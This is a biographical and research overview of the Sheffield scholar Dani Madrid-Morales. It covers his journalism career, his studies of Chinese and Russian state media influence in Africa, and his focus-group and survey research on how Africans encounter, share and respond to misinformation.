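# Dani Madrid-Morales: career and research on disinformation, Chinese media in Africa and generative AI

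## From a Barcelona newsroom to the University of Sheffield

Dani Madrid-Morales is a communication scholar at the University of Sheffield. He studies how foreign governments, especially China's, use news media to reach people in Africa, and how people there respond to false information. He worked as a journalist in Barcelona for 15 years, then completed a doctorate in Hong Kong and taught in Houston before moving to Sheffield in 2022. He is one of five scholars appointed as editors-in-chief of the *Journal of Communication*, among the most cited journals in his field, for a term due to begin in September 2026.

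Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person who passes it on means to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive or to gain an advantage. Someone who invents a bogus cure to sell pills is spreading disinformation, while a man who forwards the claim to his family in good faith is spreading misinformation. Real cases are often harder to classify. In *Global Powers, African Stories* (2025), an interview with Dalia Parete of the China Media Project, Madrid-Morales said that China mostly does not spread outright disinformation in Africa. He said it picks facts and frames them to fit people's experiences, "which makes it hard just to call it all lies."

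The Global South is a loose term for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, many of them former colonies. Chinese state media are the news outlets that the Chinese state owns. The main ones that work abroad are the news agency Xinhua, the newspaper *China Daily*, China Radio International and the television network CGTN (China Global Television Network). Madrid-Morales (2017), in *La internacionalización de los medios de comunicación chinos*, dates the name CGTN to December 2016, when Beijing rebranded the foreign channels of its state broadcaster, CCTV. CGTN Africa therefore appears as CCTV Africa in older studies.

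### Journalism in Barcelona

Madrid-Morales began by reporting on sport for local radio stations and news websites in his home town. He then worked in the newsroom of Televisió de Catalunya (TV3), the Catalan public broadcaster, as a producer and news editor on foreign affairs. His current University of Sheffield staff profile, *Dr Dani Madrid-Morales*, gives the jobs in this order and a total of 15 years, but no dates for either. If the 15 years ran up to the start of his doctorate in 2013, he was reporting by about 1998.

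He has a first degree in journalism from the Autonomous University of Barcelona. He also has two master's degrees, one in East Asian studies from the same university and one in international relations from the Free University of Berlin, according to *Dani Madrid-Morales*, a biography from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). He wrote about East Asia before Africa, which he came to through China. By 2017 he had co-written a history of Japan and a book on manga and Japanese animation, and had edited a collection on communication and power in East Asia. He had also published on fans of Korean pop music and television drama in Spain and Latin America.

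He told Parete that working in television news also taught him which outlets to trust. He and his colleagues trusted BBC reports, with a journalist's usual scepticism, but were deeply suspicious of anything from Russia or CGTN. (He said this was at "Spain's national broadcaster", which does not quite fit TV3, a Catalan channel, but Sheffield names no other television employer.) Many of the journalists he later met in African newsrooms did not rank the outlets that way. In Lesotho, one of them interrupted an interview to ask, "Why are you questioning me about China and not CNN or BBC?"

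He said the question caught him off guard because he cares about media freedom and could never see China as a good partner for journalists. He now attributes the objection to colonial history. Older African journalists remember the BBC as a tool of British rule, and many are about equally wary of every foreign outlet. He is the only source for the Lesotho story, and he did not date it. It still matters to readers of his research because a researcher who asks only about China will hear only about worries over China, as at least one of his interviewees told him.

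### Hong Kong, and the partnership with Herman Wasserman

In 2013 Madrid-Morales went to City University of Hong Kong as a Hong Kong PhD Fellow in its Department of Media and Communication. In *Global Chinese media and a decade of change*, Marsh, Madrid-Morales and Paterson identify the previous year, 2012, as a milestone in Beijing's media push abroad, when it opened television centres in Washington and Nairobi and began printing a weekly African edition of *China Daily*. In 2015 he interviewed 36 current and former staff of the Nairobi centre, CGTN Africa. Managers turned down each of his requests to observe the newsroom, and a member of staff accompanied him on all of his half-dozen short visits.

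He finished the doctorate in 2018, according to The Conversation's profile, *Dani Madrid-Morales*. His public profiles give the field as media and communication but don't give the title of the thesis. Its likely subject is Chinese media in Africa, the topic of most of his articles from those years, but this is a guess. He was also teaching before he finished, since he signed the 2017 article on CGTN Africa as a doctoral student and *profesor asociado*, which in Spain usually means a part-time lecturer.

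Madrid-Morales has since done much of his work with Herman Wasserman, a South African media scholar who also began in journalism, as a reporter for the publisher Media24. According to Stellenbosch University's *Herman Wasserman new chair of Journalism at SU* (2022), Wasserman taught at Stellenbosch from 2002 to 2007, held posts at Sheffield, Newcastle and Rhodes, and ran the University of Cape Town's Centre for Film and Media Studies from 2015 to 2020. He returned to Stellenbosch in January 2023 to chair the journalism department, and also directs the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa there, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Herman Wasserman*. Their first joint article on record, about whether Chinese media had changed the way South African journalists work, came out in 2017, while Madrid-Morales was still a doctoral student. For *How Influential Are Chinese Media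 in Africa?* (2018), which they submitted that July, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales moderated seven group discussions with 61 media students in Kenya and South Africa, on a grant from South Africa's National Research Foundation. Neither man seems to have described how they divide the work, but their separate records suggest that Wasserman brought standing in South African journalism studies and a long familiarity with the country's journalism, on which he had already written a book. Madrid-Morales brought training in East Asian studies, contacts inside CGTN Africa and, later, computational methods. Wasserman is editor-in-chief of *African Journalism Studies*, which has published at least four of Madrid-Morales's articles and includes him on its editorial board.

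### Houston

Madrid-Morales was an assistant professor of journalism at the University of Houston's Valenti School of Communication from 2018 to 2022. While there, he continued his research on Chinese media and began studying misinformation. His public profiles do not list the courses he taught at Houston.

That second line of research began in 2018, when he and Wasserman surveyed 755 people online in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. That November, in The Conversation's *Study sheds light on scourge of fake news in Africa*, they wrote that they ran the survey because researchers had studied false news mostly in the United States and Europe, although in Africa it had often taken the form of speech inciting violence, or of racist and xenophobic messages on phone platforms such as WhatsApp. The Daily Cougar (2019), Houston's student newspaper, covered the study the following August and highlighted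 that people in the three countries associated fake news with American social media. By 2021 he had published on six African countries. He also compared African and American data to study how people's political activity online relates to how they handle misinformation.

The University of Houston and the Waterhouse Institute funded research on media literacy and fact-checking in Kenya and Senegal. Mudavadi, Diop and Madrid-Morales (2024) published it with a colleague at the University of Iowa, more than two years after Madrid-Morales left Texas.

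### Sheffield and his present posts

He joined Sheffield in April 2022 as Lecturer in Journalism and Global Communication. He still holds that title, which is roughly equivalent to assistant professor in the United States. Also in 2022, Wiley published *Disinformation in the Global South*, the book he edited with Wasserman.

His duties at the university have since changed. An April 2025 copy of the University of Sheffield's page *Dr Dani Madrid-Morales* lists him as director of postgraduate research, teaching global journalism, research methods and data journalism. He now leads the MA in International Journalism and teaches a module on understanding global news. He has built a newsroom simulator for his students. He supervises three doctoral theses, none of them about Africa. They cover Chinese digital diplomacy towards Britain and Turkey, data journalism in China, and Indonesian journalism.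 Since April 2025, he has added political communication and large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts) to the subjects on which he will take doctoral students.

He leads the school's research cluster on disinformation with Ilya Yablokov. According to the University of Sheffield's *Disinformation, Information Integrity and Literacies*, the cluster brings together people from information science, journalism, communication and law for seminars, methods training and joint grant applications. Its subjects include state-sponsored disinformation, errors that spread through scientific papers, and the role of language models in spreading disinformation. It also studies information literacy, meaning how people find, judge and use information at school, at work or when they are ill.

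The two leaders also have their own project for 2025–26 with the Independent Social Research Foundation (ISRF). It focuses on Armenia, which is well outside Madrid-Morales's usual area of research. The country has a Soviet legacy of distrust and faces interference from Russia and Azerbaijan. The project uses digital ethnography, in which researchers follow how people use media day to day. According to ISRF's *Dr Dani Madrid-Morales*, the pair chose to study rural young people, displaced people and older women because earlier research had paid those groups little attention.

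Most of his commitments outside Sheffield are with the International Communication Association (ICA), the largest academic association for communication research, with more than 4,500 members in 87 countries. He was secretary of its Global Communication and Social Change Division from 2020 to 2022 and is now the division's vice-chair. According to the University of Sheffield's *Dani Madrid-Morales elected to lead division of the ICA*, he spends two years as vice-chair, planning the division's part of the annual conference, and then two as chair, setting the division's priorities and sitting on the ICA's executive board. When he was elected, he said that too much research on global communication was "driven by research agendas in the Northern Hemisphere", and that he wanted more room for scholars from elsewhere.

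The University of Sheffield announced Madrid-Morales's appointment as co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Communication* on 15 July 2026, according to the date in its *News*. The journal, in print since 1951, is the flagship of the International Communication Association (ICA). He will serve for four years alongside Wasserman, Julia Sonnevend of the New School in New York, Weiyu Zhang of the National University of Singapore and Sung-Un Yang of Boston University. In the ICA's *Call for Nominations*, the five asked for associate editors who would choose the reviewers and make the decisions in their own specialities. The chief editors will probably have much of their influence through whom they appoint and which subjects they encourage. Their stated priorities include research on "trust, authenticity and AI" and scholarship from more of the world. In the University of Sheffield's *Dr Dani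 Madrid-Morales appointed Co-Editor-in-Chief of prestigious Journal of Communication*, he said language models and social media are changing everyday life "at extraordinary speed".

He also sits on a scientific panel of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based science organisation that studies threats to the world's supply of information. IPIE started work in May 2023 with more than 200 affiliated experts, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Gina Neff and Ann Kristin Glenster join the International Panel* (2023). His panel works on indexing the information environment. IPIE's *Join us* says that panel members review and summarise research in their own fields. This is the least certain of his current posts, because the Sheffield profile leaves it out and the IPIE biography still has him in the Department of Journalism Studies,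 an older name for his part of the university.

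## Chinese and Russian media and African public opinion

Governments pay for news in other countries to influence opinion there. This works only if an outlet publishes material that suits its owner, people see that material directly or copied in local news, and it changes their minds. Writers on China in Africa often overlook these steps and treat the number of bureaus, broadcasts or satellite dishes as a measure of influence. Madrid-Morales has spent much of his career studying the steps they overlook, and he has mostly found little influence. In a 2022 survey that he and two colleagues ran in four countries, people's views of the United States, China and Russia predicted their beliefs much better than their news habits did.

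A strategic narrative is an account of events that a government promotes to shape how others see the international order. Russia's claim that NATO's expansion caused the war in Ukraine is an example. A strategic narrative can be true, false or a matter of opinion. In *The geopolitics of disinformation*, Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and Ahmed (2024) use the narrower term "strategic disinformation narrative" for one that a government designs to spread falsehoods, mislead or distort facts for geopolitical gain, but they acknowledge that the boundary between the two is often blurry.

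### What the outlets publish

In 2009 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Beijing planned to spend 45 billion yuan on expanding its main media organisations abroad. In *Why Are Chinese Media in Africa?*, Madrid-Morales (2016) asked why Chinese media had become so involved in a continent that North American and European media had long neglected. To answer this, he examined Xinhua's coverage of Africa between 1982 and 2012. As he and Wasserman later summarised his explanation, Chinese outlets wanted a larger market share and China wanted more power over the terms of global debate.

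He then studied how CGTN Africa makes its news in his doctoral thesis, *African News with Chinese Characteristics* (2018), a case study of the channel. He uses the title phrase for the hybrid news that the Nairobi staff produce as they constantly negotiate between their own judgement and the organisation's constraints. This news can still carry a clear message. *The World According to CGTN Africa*, an Alliance for Securing Democracy analysis of the channel's YouTube output, found that it portrayed Western democracies as ineffective at best and as obstacles to African development at worst, and Chinese projects as the better route to prosperity.

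Madrid-Morales has done less work on what Russian outlets publish. For this, he and his co-authors rely on other people's research, which describes how local media relay material from RT and Sputnik and how some social media pages pose as African news sites. They regard Russia's approach as information warfare but find China's harder to classify, because it mixes propaganda, ordinary image-building and disinformation.

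Madrid-Morales also wrote a chapter for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. According to the summary in Shinn (2021), *How China Influences Media in Africa*, the chapter describes long-standing imbalances between China and Africa in the volume of media exchanges, in audiences, and in people and resources. For example, Chinese media companies work across much of Africa, while African ones have little freedom to do the same in China.

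### What African newsrooms take up

The Chinese expression "borrowing boats to sail overseas" refers to getting other countries' media to carry Beijing's message. Xinhua makes this easy by offering its stories to many African newsrooms free or at a reduced price. In their study of South African journalists, Madrid-Morales and Wasserman found little effect. Some journalists occasionally took information from Chinese media, and others refused to because they saw these outlets as government mouthpieces. In his thesis, Madrid-Morales found more use in Kenya, where newspaper journalists often ran Xinhua's feature stories.

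In *Who set the narrative?* (2021), Madrid-Morales measured this across 30 African countries. He collected more than 500,000 online articles in English and French about China or COVID-19, published between January and May 2020 by African, Chinese, French, British and American outlets. The pandemic suited the study because media in every country covered it and Chinese media worked hard to promote Beijing's response.

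He looked for copying by comparing African articles with foreign ones from the previous 48 hours. Software used word counts to score each pair from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). He treated 0.97 or more as reuse, because that threshold best matched a human coder's judgement on a sample of 100 articles.

He found 21,853 reused stories. French outlets were the original source of 63.8% of them, British outlets of 23.6%, Chinese outlets of 7.9% and American outlets of 4.7%. The French news agency AFP was the largest single source. Xinhua had plenty of material, since its English service alone published about 225 stories a day that mentioned China, against 135 from Reuters. His percentages need some caution because the shares he gives for AFP, Reuters and Xinhua (about 4%, 1.6% and 0.3% of all articles) add up to more than his total for reuse from every source (4.1%). But Xinhua was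 also far behind both rivals when he counted how often articles named each agency.

Journalists can take up a theme without copying the words, so he used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together into themes and estimates each theme's share of the coverage. China's global cooperation was the leading theme in Chinese media's English coverage of China and the virus, but it was not among the top seven in any of the 16 African countries with English-language media. Discrimination against Africans in the southern Chinese city of Guangzhou made up 15% of coverage of China and the virus in Kenya and about 22% in Cameroon and The Gambia, compared with only 2% in Chinese media.

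Madrid-Morales concluded that Chinese media had little power to set the agenda in Africa, though his results include some exceptions. In The Gambia, a theme he labelled "China is in control" made up 17% of coverage, compared with 7% in China's own media. Chinese donations of medical equipment were also a leading theme in seven French-speaking countries. He acknowledges that the pandemic may have been an unusual test because journalists were scrutinising China so closely. He also left out video, which Xinhua and China's state broadcaster supply to newsrooms.

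Madrid-Morales found little copying on average but a lot at some outlets, including the South African site iol.co.za. The site published 3,456 of the articles about China, more than any other African outlet in the study. Chinese investors acquired a 20% stake in its owner, Independent Media, in 2013. DFRLab's *China’s COVID-19 messaging makes its way to South Africa* (2021) cites his finding about the site as one reason to examine Chinese influence in the country, along with the free access that Independent Media's African News Agency had to Xinhua's stories. In his interview with Parete, Madrid-Morales discussed such arrangements as a form of "information laundering", in which newsrooms run free material from Xinhua or the Russian video agency Ruptly and don't always disclose the source.

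Some observers think the campaign is working better than this. In Wayne State University's *China flexes its media muscle in Africa*, a researcher on Chinese influence writes that it "appears to be paying dividends" in favourable coverage, though a backlash is beginning. Both accounts could be right, since many favourable articles can still make up a small share of the news.

China may also influence journalists in ways that copy-matching software would miss. The Nigerian-born media scholar Emeka Umejei, who interviewed journalists in 14 African countries for a recent book, told Lingua Sinica that many go on Chinese training programmes expecting to learn their craft, but are instead taken sightseeing, subtly pressured and left feeling indebted. If that feeling led a journalist to drop a critical story, there would be no text for the software to match.

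### Who watches and reads Chinese media

In group discussions for their 2018 study, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales asked 61 media students where they got their daily news, and only one named a Chinese source. The researchers then showed them two television reports on the West African Ebola outbreak, one from Al Jazeera and one from CGTN, with the logos hidden. Students at three universities preferred CGTN's report, which they found more balanced and more focused on solutions, while students at three others preferred Al Jazeera's, which they found more personal and engaging. A Cape Town student praised the CGTN report as objective and responsible. When she learned that it was CGTN's, she insisted that it must have come from a London news agency, although a CGTN reporter had made it.

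CGTN's name put some of these students off more than its journalism did. But this was an informal test with one pair of clips, and students in the same group tended to agree with one another, so seven groups are weaker evidence than 61 separate answers would have been. The researchers also used the discussions to dispute a 2016 study by Catie Snow Bailard, who had linked the spread of Chinese media in six African countries to improving opinions of China. They found it "difficult to imagine" that the media had played any part when so few people were watching, but discussions with media students in two countries are limited evidence for that conclusion.

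For *How effective are Chinese media in shaping audiences' attitudes towards China?*, Madrid-Morales and Wasserman (2022) surveyed 5,876 people online. The surveys ran in Kenya and South Africa in 2017–18, 2020 and 2021, and in Nigeria in the first two rounds. CGTN's audience was small but growing. The share of respondents who had watched it for news in the past week rose from 5.5% to 6.3% in Kenya and from 1.6% to 7.1% in South Africa, and reached 11% in Nigeria by 2020. The BBC reached more than 30% in all three countries, while China Radio International and *China Daily* each stayed below 3%.

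The researchers measured attitudes to China by averaging people's agreement with six statements on a scale from 0 to 4. In the 2021 data from Kenya and South Africa, each additional Chinese outlet a person used was associated with a score 0.18 points higher, after allowing for age, education, general news habits and other differences. Subscribing to StarTimes, a Chinese pay-TV company, was associated with a difference of the same size.

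Madrid-Morales and Wasserman wrote that they could not establish cause, but that it would be "a logical conclusion" to assume that more exposure leads to better attitudes. It is equally possible that people who already like China choose to watch CGTN. About 2% of respondents used two or more Chinese outlets, and they also consumed much more news of every kind than the rest. Overall attitudes toward China worsened as CGTN's audience grew. Kenya's average score fell from 2.22 in 2018 to 1.72 in 2020, then recovered only to 1.94. The pandemic is the likely reason for the fall, and any effect CGTN had on its viewers' attitudes was too small to offset it.

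The choice of countries is another weakness, which the whole field shares. A literature review published by the International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR) found that researchers had concentrated on CGTN and rarely looked beyond Kenya and South Africa. Madrid-Morales's COVID-19 study avoids both problems. The 2022 audience study does so in part, since it included Nigeria and asked about other Chinese outlets, but its analysis of attitudes used only data from Kenya and South Africa.

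### The four-country survey

For *The geopolitics of disinformation*, Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and Saifuddin Ahmed, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, surveyed 4,613 people online in Angola, Ethiopia, South Africa and Zambia in November and December 2022. They chose these countries for their close ties with China, Russia or both. Respondents rated four statements from 1 ("definitely not true") to 4 ("definitely true"). The researchers took the statements from a longer list they had drawn up of narratives that Beijing or Moscow favours, keeping the four that experts considered most prevalent.

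They expected belief to be highest in South Africa, then the only African member of the BRICS group alongside Brazil, Russia, India and China. They also expected it to be higher among people who got news from Chinese or Russian outlets or had a favourable view of either country, and lower among people with a favourable view of the United States. They measured these views by asking respondents whether each power was a partner and whether its influence was good for their country, then combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

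The table gives the average answer in each country. The last two columns show how much answers differed when people had a favourable view of the United States, and when they had a favourable view of China (for the first two statements) or Russia (for the others).

| Statement | Angola | Ethiopia | South Africa | Zambia | View of US | View of China or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign forces organised the 2019 Hong Kong protests | 2.40 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 2.43 | −0.14 | 0.16 |
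| A war in Taiwan would be the United States' fault | 2.34 | 2.68 | 2.47 | 2.32 | −0.65 | 0.26 |
| The war in Ukraine is a consequence of NATO's expansion | 2.90 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.85 | −0.32 | 0.37 |
| Sanctions on Russia are the main cause of the food and energy crises | 2.90 | 2.91 | 3.07 | 2.91 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |

The results only partly supported the prediction about South Africa. South Africans were clearly the most inclined to blame sanctions, but Ethiopians were the most inclined to blame the United States over Taiwan, and South Africa's average on NATO was below Angola's and Zambia's.

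The figures in the last two columns are regression coefficients, which estimate how answers differ between people who differ in one respect but are alike in everything else the researchers measured. For example, among people of the same age, sex, education and country, with the same news habits and the same view of China, those with the best possible view of the United States have a predicted answer on Taiwan 0.65 points lower than those with the worst (−0.65). That is about two-thirds of the distance from "probably true" to "probably not true". In a similar comparison, people with the best view of China have a predicted answer 0.26 points higher than those with the worst. These average differences don't show that changing someone's view of a country would change their answer.

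The researchers found no statistically significant link between getting news from Chinese or Russian outlets and believing the statements, in any of the eight combinations of outlet, type of media and statement they tested. News from American outlets was linked only to belief in the statement about NATO. People who got it through social media were more likely to believe that statement, while those who got it through traditional media were less likely to. People who saw a greater risk of foreign interference in their elections were more likely to believe all four statements.

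The models explain only 12% of the variation in people's answers on Taiwan, 8% on NATO and 3% on sanctions. The article gives 32% for Hong Kong, which looks like a misprint because the coefficients are so small. The sample was young, urban and educated, with an average age of 31, and 69% lived in or around the capital. Madrid-Morales and colleagues point out that online influence campaigns often target such people. But the results may not hold for rural Zambians who get their news from the radio.

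### Whether the two surveys conflict

In the earlier survey, Chinese media use was associated with better attitudes to China, but in the later one it was not consistently associated with believing particular claims. These results are compatible because the surveys measured different outcomes. Only South Africa was in both analyses.

The researchers also controlled for people's view of China in the later survey. If watching CGTN makes people like China more, and liking China makes them more likely to believe Beijing's account of Taiwan, this control would hide that effect, and CGTN would appear to have had none.

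Any such influence would probably be tiny. The 0.18 points in the earlier survey are about 4.5% of a 0-to-4 scale. Multiplying that by the 0.26 for Taiwan gives an increase in belief of about 0.01 points for each Chinese outlet a person uses. This estimate is rough because the two surveys measured views of China differently and neither established cause.

The later survey could also have missed a direct effect because so few respondents used these outlets. The coefficient for Russian news on social media and the NATO statement was 0.10, with a standard error of 0.20. The plausible range runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than the 0.37 coefficient for a favourable view of Russia. But with audiences this small, direct viewing of Chinese and Russian outlets can't explain much of what the public believes.

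Both surveys relied on people's own reports of what they had watched or read in the past week, and people forget some of it. Someone who reads a Xinhua story on a South African website will also report the website, not Xinhua, so neither survey captures Chinese content carried by other outlets (the "borrowed boats"). Neither survey followed the same people for several years, which could show whether their news habits or their opinions changed first.

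The word "disinformation" fits some of the four statements better than others. Whether foreign forces organised the Hong Kong protests is a question of fact. Whether sanctions were the main cause of the food and energy crises is partly a question of fact, but it also depends on how people weigh several causes. Informed people interpret the role of NATO's expansion in the Ukraine war differently, and assigning blame for a war over Taiwan that had not happened means judging a hypothetical. Someone who agreed with all four statements might have believed propaganda or might distrust American foreign policy.

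This also affects how to interpret the largest coefficient. Saying that a war would be America's fault is close to expressing a low opinion of America, so a correlation between the two is expected. The link is much weaker for the statements about Hong Kong and sanctions, which don't name the United States or an alliance it leads. All four statements also favoured Beijing or Moscow, and respondents had no "don't know" option, so some agreement may have come from people who were guessing or who tend to agree with any survey statement. Including a few pro-Western claims would have helped to show how much.

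Madrid-Morales and colleagues suggest support for these narratives may be a response to decades of American intervention in Africa and elsewhere, rather than a success for Chinese or Russian influence operations. They therefore want efforts against disinformation to go beyond debunking false claims. Their explanation is plausible and fits what African journalists have told Madrid-Morales about colonial history, but the survey did not ask people why they held their views. Most respondents also thought well of the United States. Its average score ranged from 0.75 in South Africa to 0.88 in Angola and was higher than China's in all four countries.

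## How people in Africa meet, share and respond to misinformation

The four-country survey covered claims that suit the Chinese or Russian government. In his other audience studies, Madrid-Morales asked more open questions about false information, and people in Africa mostly described claims about everyday matters, such as a bogus offer of a motorbike for 20,000 Kenyan shillings, a scholarship that required a payment first, or a rumour that mosquito nets make men impotent. He and his colleagues have studied how people come across such claims, why they share them and who they think should stop them.

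Almost all of this work relies on what people say about their own habits. The audience data date from about 2018 to 2021, before AI-generated falsehoods were common.

### Exposure

Wasserman and Madrid-Morales published their first results, from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, in *An Exploratory Study of "Fake News" and Media Trust* (2019). The article uses two waves of an online survey with 1,847 respondents, who probably include the 755 people in the pair's 2018 account as an early part of the sample. *Misinformation and Digital Inequalities* (Gondwe, Madrid-Morales and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the full sample, 90% of Kenyans, 93% of Nigerians and 76% of South Africans said they sometimes or often came across made-up political news.

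These figures show how much false news people think they see. People who distrust the press will count more stories as fake, and nobody will count a false story they believe. In South Africa, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales found that people who reported more exposure trusted the media less, but either could cause the other. Their respondents were also highly educated, so the percentages are a poor guide to whole populations.

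The 2025 article, by Gregory Gondwe, Madrid-Morales, Melissa Tully and Wasserman, covers a much wider range of people. It draws on 24 focus groups with 182 participants in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Each country had four groups, divided by age (at 50) and by whether participants lived in a town or the countryside. The researchers wanted to know whether digital inequalities, meaning differences in people's access to technology and skill in using it, explain who encounters misinformation and how they respond.

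Limited internet access partly explained how people responded to misinformation. A Zambian farmer over 50 told the moderator that his village had no electricity, let alone the internet. Villagers in Zimbabwe used WhatsApp because it was cheap or even free, but they could not afford the data to check rumours on Google or fact-checking websites.

Some participants without WhatsApp or Facebook accounts still heard the latest online falsehoods at church or while shopping. Gondwe and colleagues link this to "pavement media", a term for the conversations, sermons, songs and graffiti through which news travels in public places. Radio also spreads false claims. One Zambian recalled a local station reporting that a woman found naked early one morning was a witch, although people in the area knew she had mental health problems.

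Participants often blamed older or less educated people for believing whatever they received, and some older people agreed. Other participants, in Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, instead blamed young people for sharing without thinking. The researchers found little evidence that age or place of residence determined how people dealt with misinformation. Older people were often less skilled with technology but more likely to read the news critically. One rural Zimbabwean over 50 compared the *Chronicle*, whose political loyalties were well known locally, with two other newspapers and trusted a story more if all three agreed.

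That finding is useful evidence against the stereotype that grandparents are gullible, but it comes from groups of four to ten people, too few to show how common any habit is. The researchers also recruited rural participants through elders and community leaders, who may have suggested confident talkers. Gondwe and colleagues warn that they may have missed people who are entirely offline.

### Sharing

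In the 2019 survey article, 29% of Kenyans, 25% of South Africans and 18% of Nigerians said they had shared a political story online that they thought at the time was made up. In *Motivations for Sharing Misinformation* (2021), Madrid-Morales, Wasserman, Gondwe, Tully, Emeka Umejei and three colleagues investigated why people do this. Between August 2019 and January 2020, they held 12 focus groups with 94 university students in the same six countries as the study of digital inequalities, with one undergraduate and one postgraduate group in each country.

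Moderators first showed the students two hoaxes from the fact-checking organisation Africa Check's database, one about plastic rice from China and the other about radiation from mobile phones. The students then saw a made-up political story from a news website in their own country. They reacted so differently to the hoaxes and the political story that the researchers concluded that motives for sharing depend on the topic.

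Students who would share the health and food stories said they wanted to warn others. Kenyans felt the same about reports of terrorism, and Nigerians about reports of xenophobic attacks in South Africa. Many felt they had a duty to warn people even if they weren't sure a story was true. One Zambian argued that checking takes too long, and that sharing a warning saves lives if it's true and harms nobody if it's false.

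This argument is reasonable when following the warning is harmless, as with avoiding a brand of rice, but not when it is dangerous. People who share warnings "just in case" overlook that risk. A Zambian in the other set of focus groups said that people had stopped using mosquito nets because of the rumour about impotence, and that several had then died of malaria, though this is one person's account.

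Humour was the main reason for sharing the political stories. A Zimbabwean postgraduate said he would forward one as a joke, and "as long as it's a joke, I don't need to verify." Madrid-Morales and colleagues connect this with a long tradition of satire in countries where governments or elites control the press. They don't treat every case of knowingly sharing a false story as disinformation, because someone who shares an obvious parody isn't trying to deceive anyone. But the next person to receive the story may not know it began as a joke.

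Fewer students would share a political story because it matched their views or because it would start a debate. Most said they had no interest in politics. In Zimbabwe, some worried about losing their friends' trust, and one was afraid to share political stories because of talk that someone might be monitoring WhatsApp messages.

None of the students said they wanted to cause chaos, a motive other researchers had found in Denmark and the United States. This is weak evidence that none of them did, since few people would admit to it in front of other students.

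The country comparisons are also uncertain. In the survey, Kenyans and South Africans were the most likely to say they had knowingly shared made-up political news, but in the focus groups they were among the least interested in sharing it. Nigerians showed the opposite pattern. The two studies asked different questions of different people, and two groups of students can't represent a country. The desire to warn others is better supported because it came up in all six countries, and earlier studies had found it in Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore.

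University students are also unusual in that many of them could spot poor editing, thin sourcing and outlandish claims. They considered themselves less vulnerable to misinformation than their parents, but some still thought the rice story might be true because the fictional account that posted it had a blue tick.

### Who should respond, and the argument over new laws

In *Who is Responsible for Stopping the Spread of Misinformation?* (2022), Tully, Madrid-Morales and colleagues studied what audiences in six African countries wanted done about misinformation. Their 36 focus groups match the total of the 12 student groups and the 24 others, so the three articles probably draw on the same conversations. Participants considered misinformation a problem if it caused harm or could do so. They thought individuals and institutions shared the responsibility for stopping it.

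People disagree about how much power the state should have over misinformation, even if they support sharing responsibility in general. All but one of the Nigerian students in the 2021 study favoured laws against fake news, even if these limited personal freedom somewhat, and many feared that false stories would worsen ethnic tensions. In most of the other countries, postgraduates tended to support tougher laws, while undergraduates tended to oppose them.

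For *Stakeholder perceptions of regulatory responses to misinformation in Kenya and Senegal* (2024), Mudavadi, Matanji, Madrid-Morales, Tully and Layire Diop interviewed 24 people in Kenya and 22 in Senegal between March and June 2021. The interviewees included journalists, fact-checkers, policy experts, academics and religious leaders. Forty-three of the 46 knew of laws against spreading misinformation, but interviewees said the authorities were not enforcing these laws.

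The Senegalese media professionals wanted stricter laws. They worried about how easily false claims spread and their possible effects, especially during the pandemic. One policymaker argued that since society has to live with misinformation, the law must set limits and provide "punishments commensurate with the offenses committed." A journalist wanted the government to find out the names and addresses of people who run social media platforms, and to supervise and train those people.

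Kenyan media professionals feared that sort of power. They said earlier governments had used the law to intimidate journalists and suppress investigations, and one journalist said that if the state received this mandate, "the freedom of the press will suffer." Kenya already had a 2018 law that punishes the spread of false information with a fine of $50,000 or up to two years in prison. A Kenyan policymaker said its provisions were so broad that they could catch many ordinary users of digital technology. She added that they brought back criminal defamation, which a court had declared unconstitutional, and that intent to deceive is hard to judge.

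Although some Kenyans rejected regulation, one fact-checker wanted the government to enforce its existing laws properly and said he would support new ones if enforcement revealed gaps. Others wanted the media to regulate themselves. Another fact-checker wanted the government to make data readily available, because journalists struggled to get the official information they needed to debunk claims.

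Mudavadi and colleagues suggest that the two countries may differ because people trust their institutions to different degrees, but they say this needs more research. Wasserman shares the Kenyans' concern, saying in Derome's *Disinformation in Africa*, a 2024 article for *Québec Science* magazine, that governments too often use such laws to muzzle the media or criminalise criticism. The Kenyans' argument in these interviews was also more specific, because they could point to the wording of a law and to past abuses. Neither side had evidence on whether laws reduce misinformation.

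### Fact-checks, media literacy and what people do already

Interviewees in Kenya and Senegal thought that teaching media literacy, the ability to find, judge and use media critically, would do more good in the long run than punishment. Frankline Matanji, Tully, Madrid-Morales and others examined this preference through 42 interviews in *Media Literacy and Fact-Checking as Proactive and Reactive Responses to Misinformation* (2026). As the title suggests, they treat literacy as a way to prepare people for false claims and fact-checking as a way to answer claims already in circulation. In *What is media literacy and why does it matter?*, Diop, Madrid-Morales and Matanji (2025) focused on the views of Senegalese media professionals.

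In *Exploring Audience Agency in Countering Misinformation*, Madrid-Morales, Tully and colleagues (2025) compared 41 interviews with media professionals and policy experts to 50 with social media users. The interviews took place in Kenya and Senegal from March to June 2021. By "agency" they mean people's capacity to act for themselves. The users said they rarely sought out fact-checks or media literacy lessons.

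The two groups also meant different things by misinformation. Professionals thought of bad journalism and political manipulation, while users thought of false promises forwarded by friends and relatives, such as fake job advertisements, fake discounts meant to steal personal details, and a claim that the International Monetary Fund was giving money to residents. One Kenyan lawyer knew of someone who had lost 70,000 shillings this way. A newsroom that checks only politicians' speeches will miss much of what bothers users. Africa Check already debunks common scams, and the researchers present this as an example to follow.

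Some of the difference may come from the interviews, as the researchers acknowledge. They asked the two groups different questions, and they asked professionals about their work. The questions probably also shaped the results of the study's word analysis, which used software to count the words people used within seven words of "misinformation" or "fake news". Professionals' most common words included "news", "media" and "government", while those of users, who had been asked about COVID-19, included "vaccine", "health" and "covid". The finding about scams depends mainly on the researchers' reading of the transcripts.

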